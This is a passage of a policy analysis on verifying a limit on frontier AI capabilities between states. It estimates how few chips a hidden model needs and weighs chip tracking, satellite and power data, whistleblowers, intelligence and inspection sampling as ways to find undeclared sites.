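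Disuse might be less of a problem between the United States and China, since neither would be deterred by a third country's patron and each would have a direct interest in catching the other. But each request would invite one in return, so a government with secrets might prefer not to make one. AI inspections also differ from chemical ones because inspectors have to judge whether an ability is dangerous enough to matter, rather than whether a banned substance is present.

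Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in a site's use of computing power could lead to an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. An agreement could apply the same idea to test scores, but the false-alarm rate would determine how many innocent sites are inspected. In the example of the 400 deployments, a trigger based on the first test alone would send inspectors to about 20 permitted deployments in every round. If the trigger also required a second test with independent errors, inspectors would visit a permitted deployment about once every five rounds.

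## Dealing with models at undeclared sites

Inspectors can only test models they can access, and a host with a forbidden model has a strong incentive to keep it away from declared sites. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a ban on AI research, and notes that model evaluations cannot work if development is entirely secret. Secret sites are a worse problem for a capability limit, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

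### How many chips a model needs

The usual case for monitoring computing power is that large-scale AI development needs large clusters of chips, which are easier to find than data or algorithms. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) makes this argument, which is a good one for training. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the weights, so developers put thousands of chips close together with very fast connections. A model in use exchanges only text with the outside world, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out. Copies can therefore run in separate buildings with ordinary connections.

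A model with a trillion weights needs about one terabyte of memory if each weight is stored in one byte, rather than the two bytes assumed in the earlier example. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so the model needs two such servers. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each, has about 1.1 terabytes. That is just enough to hold the weights, with little room left for the text the model is processing.

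The number of users matters much more than the size of the model. At the earlier rate of 2,000 tokens per second, one chip generates about 173 million tokens a day. The workloads in this table are invented, and the power figures assume one kilowatt per chip.

| Use | Tokens written per day | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 specialists, 50 million tokens each | 1 billion | 6, so one or two servers to hold the model | About 10–20 kW |
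| 10,000 officials, 1 million each | 10 billion | About 60 | 0.06 MW |
| Public chat service with 10 million users, 20,000 each | 200 billion | About 1,200 | 1.2 MW |
| AI agents for a million workers, 5 million each | 5 trillion | About 29,000 | 29 MW |

Real sites would need more chips than this, perhaps two or three times as many, because demand peaks at certain hours. A single server would also generate text more slowly than assumed in the table, since the weights take up most of its memory. But the differences between the rows are much larger than these errors.

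A team of government hackers or a small group of intelligence analysts could therefore use a frontier model at a very small site. A public service, or a model that does much of the work in a large economy, would need a larger site. Automated AI research is somewhere in between. Running the models that act as researchers might take only a few dozen chips, but their experiments would need additional chips, and large experiments would need far more.

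The draft treaty that Scher starts from requires states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) explains why the limit now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The change makes it nearly twice as expensive to train a large model on many small unregistered clusters. It does much less to restrict inference, because the trillion-weight model in the example fits within 1,280 gigabytes and so can still run on an unregistered cluster. To register every site that could run such a model, the parties would have to lower the limit to a single server or less, and many universities and small companies would then have to register too.

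### Chip production and sales records

A hidden site needs chips, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An authority could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. This works about as well for small sites as for large ones, because the authority would be tracking chips rather than buildings. That is the main reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres.

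Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in the category attributed to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. The sites Epoch has identified house only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

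A million missing chips would make more than 60,000 groups of 16. Even if the records accounted for 99.9% of all chips, the remaining 20,000 or so would still make about 1,260 groups. Good records could therefore rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips long before they could rule out a hidden copy of a model.

Smuggling adds to the gap. In November 2026, President Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, his third such order that year, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* That month, the United States and nine partners also signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technologies, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. China did not sign, and its foreign ministry criticised exclusive groupings in the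 field. A bilateral agreement would instead need production and sales records, including those of Chinese factories, that both governments could check.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest checking customs data for imports that far exceed what a region's declared sites need, and having banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Both methods are less useful for smaller sites, because a purchase of two servers looks like thousands of others, while an unexplained shipment of 10,000 chips should stand out. Customs data also doesn't cover chips that a country makes for itself.

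### Satellite images and power data

Satellites work well for finding large sites and need no permission from the host. A data centre differs from other buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts but fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. A site of that size usually has large cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have. Smaller sites can use the same cooling units as a hotel or a supermarket.

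| H100s at the site | Power | Satellite images | Power data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually enough to recognise the site | Visible to the utility, but similar to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | Similar to a large hospital or cold store |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, as the site fits into a 12-metre container | Similar to millions of ordinary businesses |

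The first row assumes that the host is not trying to hide the site. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open analysis, in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies probably have better images and programs.

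Power data may not distinguish data centres from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which also draw a constant load day and night. Inspectors would need the utility to cooperate too, and in many countries the state under inspection owns it. Wasil and colleagues warn that rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations.

Both methods can still help produce a list of places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and inspectors could plausibly check each one. The estimate for sites above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000. If each inspection took a day, 100 teams would need 300 working days to visit 30,000 sites, and the list would still omit any site that nobody had labelled as a data centre. Combining satellite and power data would shorten the list, because a building that looks ordinary from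 above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity.

According to Wasil and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images in a more limited way, to check states' declarations and plan inspections. This would suit an AI agreement too, because images could show that a declared site is much larger than expected from its register, or that a new building has appeared next to it.

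In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100s in data centres on the seabed. They found that heat would rarely reveal a working site except in shallow, calm water. Sound would be slightly more useful, but hard to link to a particular source. Inspectors would have the best chance of detecting a site during construction, because a small number of large shipyards make the pressure vessels and only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables.

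Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground site or one disguised as an industrial building, partly because large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Inference tolerates failures better, because other servers can take over the work of a broken one. Their conclusion is less reassuring, then, about a small site that only runs a model, although such a site would still need a cable and a ship to lay it.

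### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Scher expects whistleblowing and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests copying its incentives and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

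The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *q* of reporting the site within a year, the probability of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

With *q* = 1%, a project known to 300 people has a 95% chance of exposure, but one known to 20 people has an 18% chance. The independence assumption tends to overstate the chance of exposure, because a state can choose people for their loyalty and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also consider it unclear how effective whistleblowing would be, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

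MIRI makes a stronger claim about secret training on scattered clusters. It argues that such training would take tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that no government could be sure every technician would keep the secret. This is persuasive for training, but running one model at one site would take only a handful of technicians.

A host might block its employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Inspectors still have to know whom to interview. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, so a research ban could cover most of them. A capability limit is harder to enforce this way, because competent system administrators can run a finished model, and there are far more of them. Better lie detection would help, but Scher notes that scientists have not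 established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

Intelligence agencies can combine evidence from intercepted messages, informants, purchases and satellite images, and may find a site that no single source would reveal. But their methods also get weaker as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that most of a training cluster's distinctive traffic stays inside the building, and a model serving 20 people exchanges little data with the outside. Sensors that pick up vibrations or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country.

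A government may also be unwilling to show its evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that outsiders have difficulty verifying intelligence findings. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found. Intelligence is therefore best used to choose where to hold a challenge inspection, so that inspectors can look for themselves. The agreement should also protect countries' ability to gather such evidence. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed each side to use its own satellites and other technical means, and forbade interference with them.

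### Signs of a model at work

Inspectors may notice what a model does even if they cannot find the chips it runs on. Scher and Thiergart think it may be fairly easy to estimate the capabilities of widely used models by trying them out or by looking at their effects on the economy and automation. They expect states to want to use powerful models widely because the economic benefits would be large. They think secret internal use is harder to notice, and that important uses such as AI development and cyber operations may be difficult to detect.

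The clearest signs of undeclared models come from public products, which inspectors can buy access to and test. If a product performs above the limit and none of the company's declared deployments does, that is good evidence that another model exists somewhere. The company's filters may hide some of the model's ability, but they are unlikely to make a weak model look strong.

Economic effects take longer to appear and are harder to interpret. A country's software exports might rise because of a forbidden model, a permitted one that companies had learned to use better, or a change in the exchange rate. Economic data could at most help inspectors decide which industries to examine, and it would not help them detect a model used by a few hundred officials.

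Cyber operations leave some evidence with the victims. If a state's hackers suddenly began using many more previously unknown security holes, or attacking far more targets at once, its rivals would reasonably suspect a new model. But a larger team of skilled people could produce the same pattern. Victims also often discover an intrusion months later or never, and they can't easily tell which state was responsible. Even a rival whose suspicion was correct would need a way to raise it. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents in September 2026, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA.

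Secret AI research may be noticeable when its results are used on large clusters, where they are most valuable. Scher expects those clusters to be known and monitored under an agreement, and suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs there for new methods. A method that nobody has declared developing may have come from a hidden site. A sudden rise in the scores of declared models would also suggest hidden research. Neither check would work if the researchers kept their results at the hidden site, but they would then be limited to the chips they had there.

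Scher and Thiergart also mention a much more aggressive option, in which intelligence services steal a foreign model and evaluate it themselves. This is the only way to run a capability test on a hidden model without the host's cooperation. But it would create another copy of a dangerous model, and an agreement meant partly to discourage theft could hardly authorise it.

### Why coverage matters more than a better test

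The chance that inspectors catch a forbidden model at a declared site is the product of three probabilities:

*P* = *c* × *d* × *t*,

where *c* is the probability that the model is at a declared site, *d* the probability that inspectors draw it within a year, and *t* the probability that the test recognises it. The monthly sampling described earlier gave *d* = 92%, and the test in that example had *t* = 70%.

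| Case | *c* | *d* | *t* | Chance of detection in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 92% | 70% | 19% |
| Every deployment tested | 30% | 100% | 70% | 21% |
| Perfect test | 30% | 92% | 100% | 28% |
| Wider coverage | 90% | 92% | 70% | 58% |

With *c* at 30%, better testing cannot raise the chance of detection above 30%. Wider coverage triples the chance of detection without any change to the test. This calculation assumes that a model that passes once will always pass. Using the earlier figure of 83% for repeated independent tests at declared sites, the overall chance would be 25% with the lower coverage and 75% with the higher.

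Negotiators should not treat *c* as the share of chips at declared sites, because a host can choose where to run a forbidden model and would avoid the places inspectors visit. Declared sites might hold 95% of a country's chips and still have only a 30% chance of holding the model. The two figures are closer when the undeclared chips are too few, or too scattered, for the intended use. A public chat service may reach that point quite early, but a model used by a team of 20 specialists may never reach it.

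Scher and Thiergart suggest several ways to raise coverage, most of which have to start years before an agreement. Governments could offer tax breaks or technical support to universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres. Developers could keep the weights of their most capable models in a few monitored places from the day training begins. Scher and Thiergart think this may be the only chance to monitor all use of a model, but security that can stop the most capable states from stealing the weights could take many years to build. It also has to guard against the host, which may want to take a copy.

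Searching for undeclared sites also raises the chance of detection. Suppose chip records, satellites, informants and intelligence together have a 20% chance of finding the hidden site within a year. If inspectors then test the model there with the same 70% chance of recognising it, the overall chance of detection rises from 19% to about 29%, slightly more than a perfect test would achieve at declared sites alone.

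The agreement could treat an unregistered site above the registration limit as a breach in itself. Inspectors would then not have to prove what the model can do, and the total would rise to about 33%. Counting chips is also much easier than judging a disputed score. But at a site below the limit, inspectors would still have to show that the model itself was forbidden.
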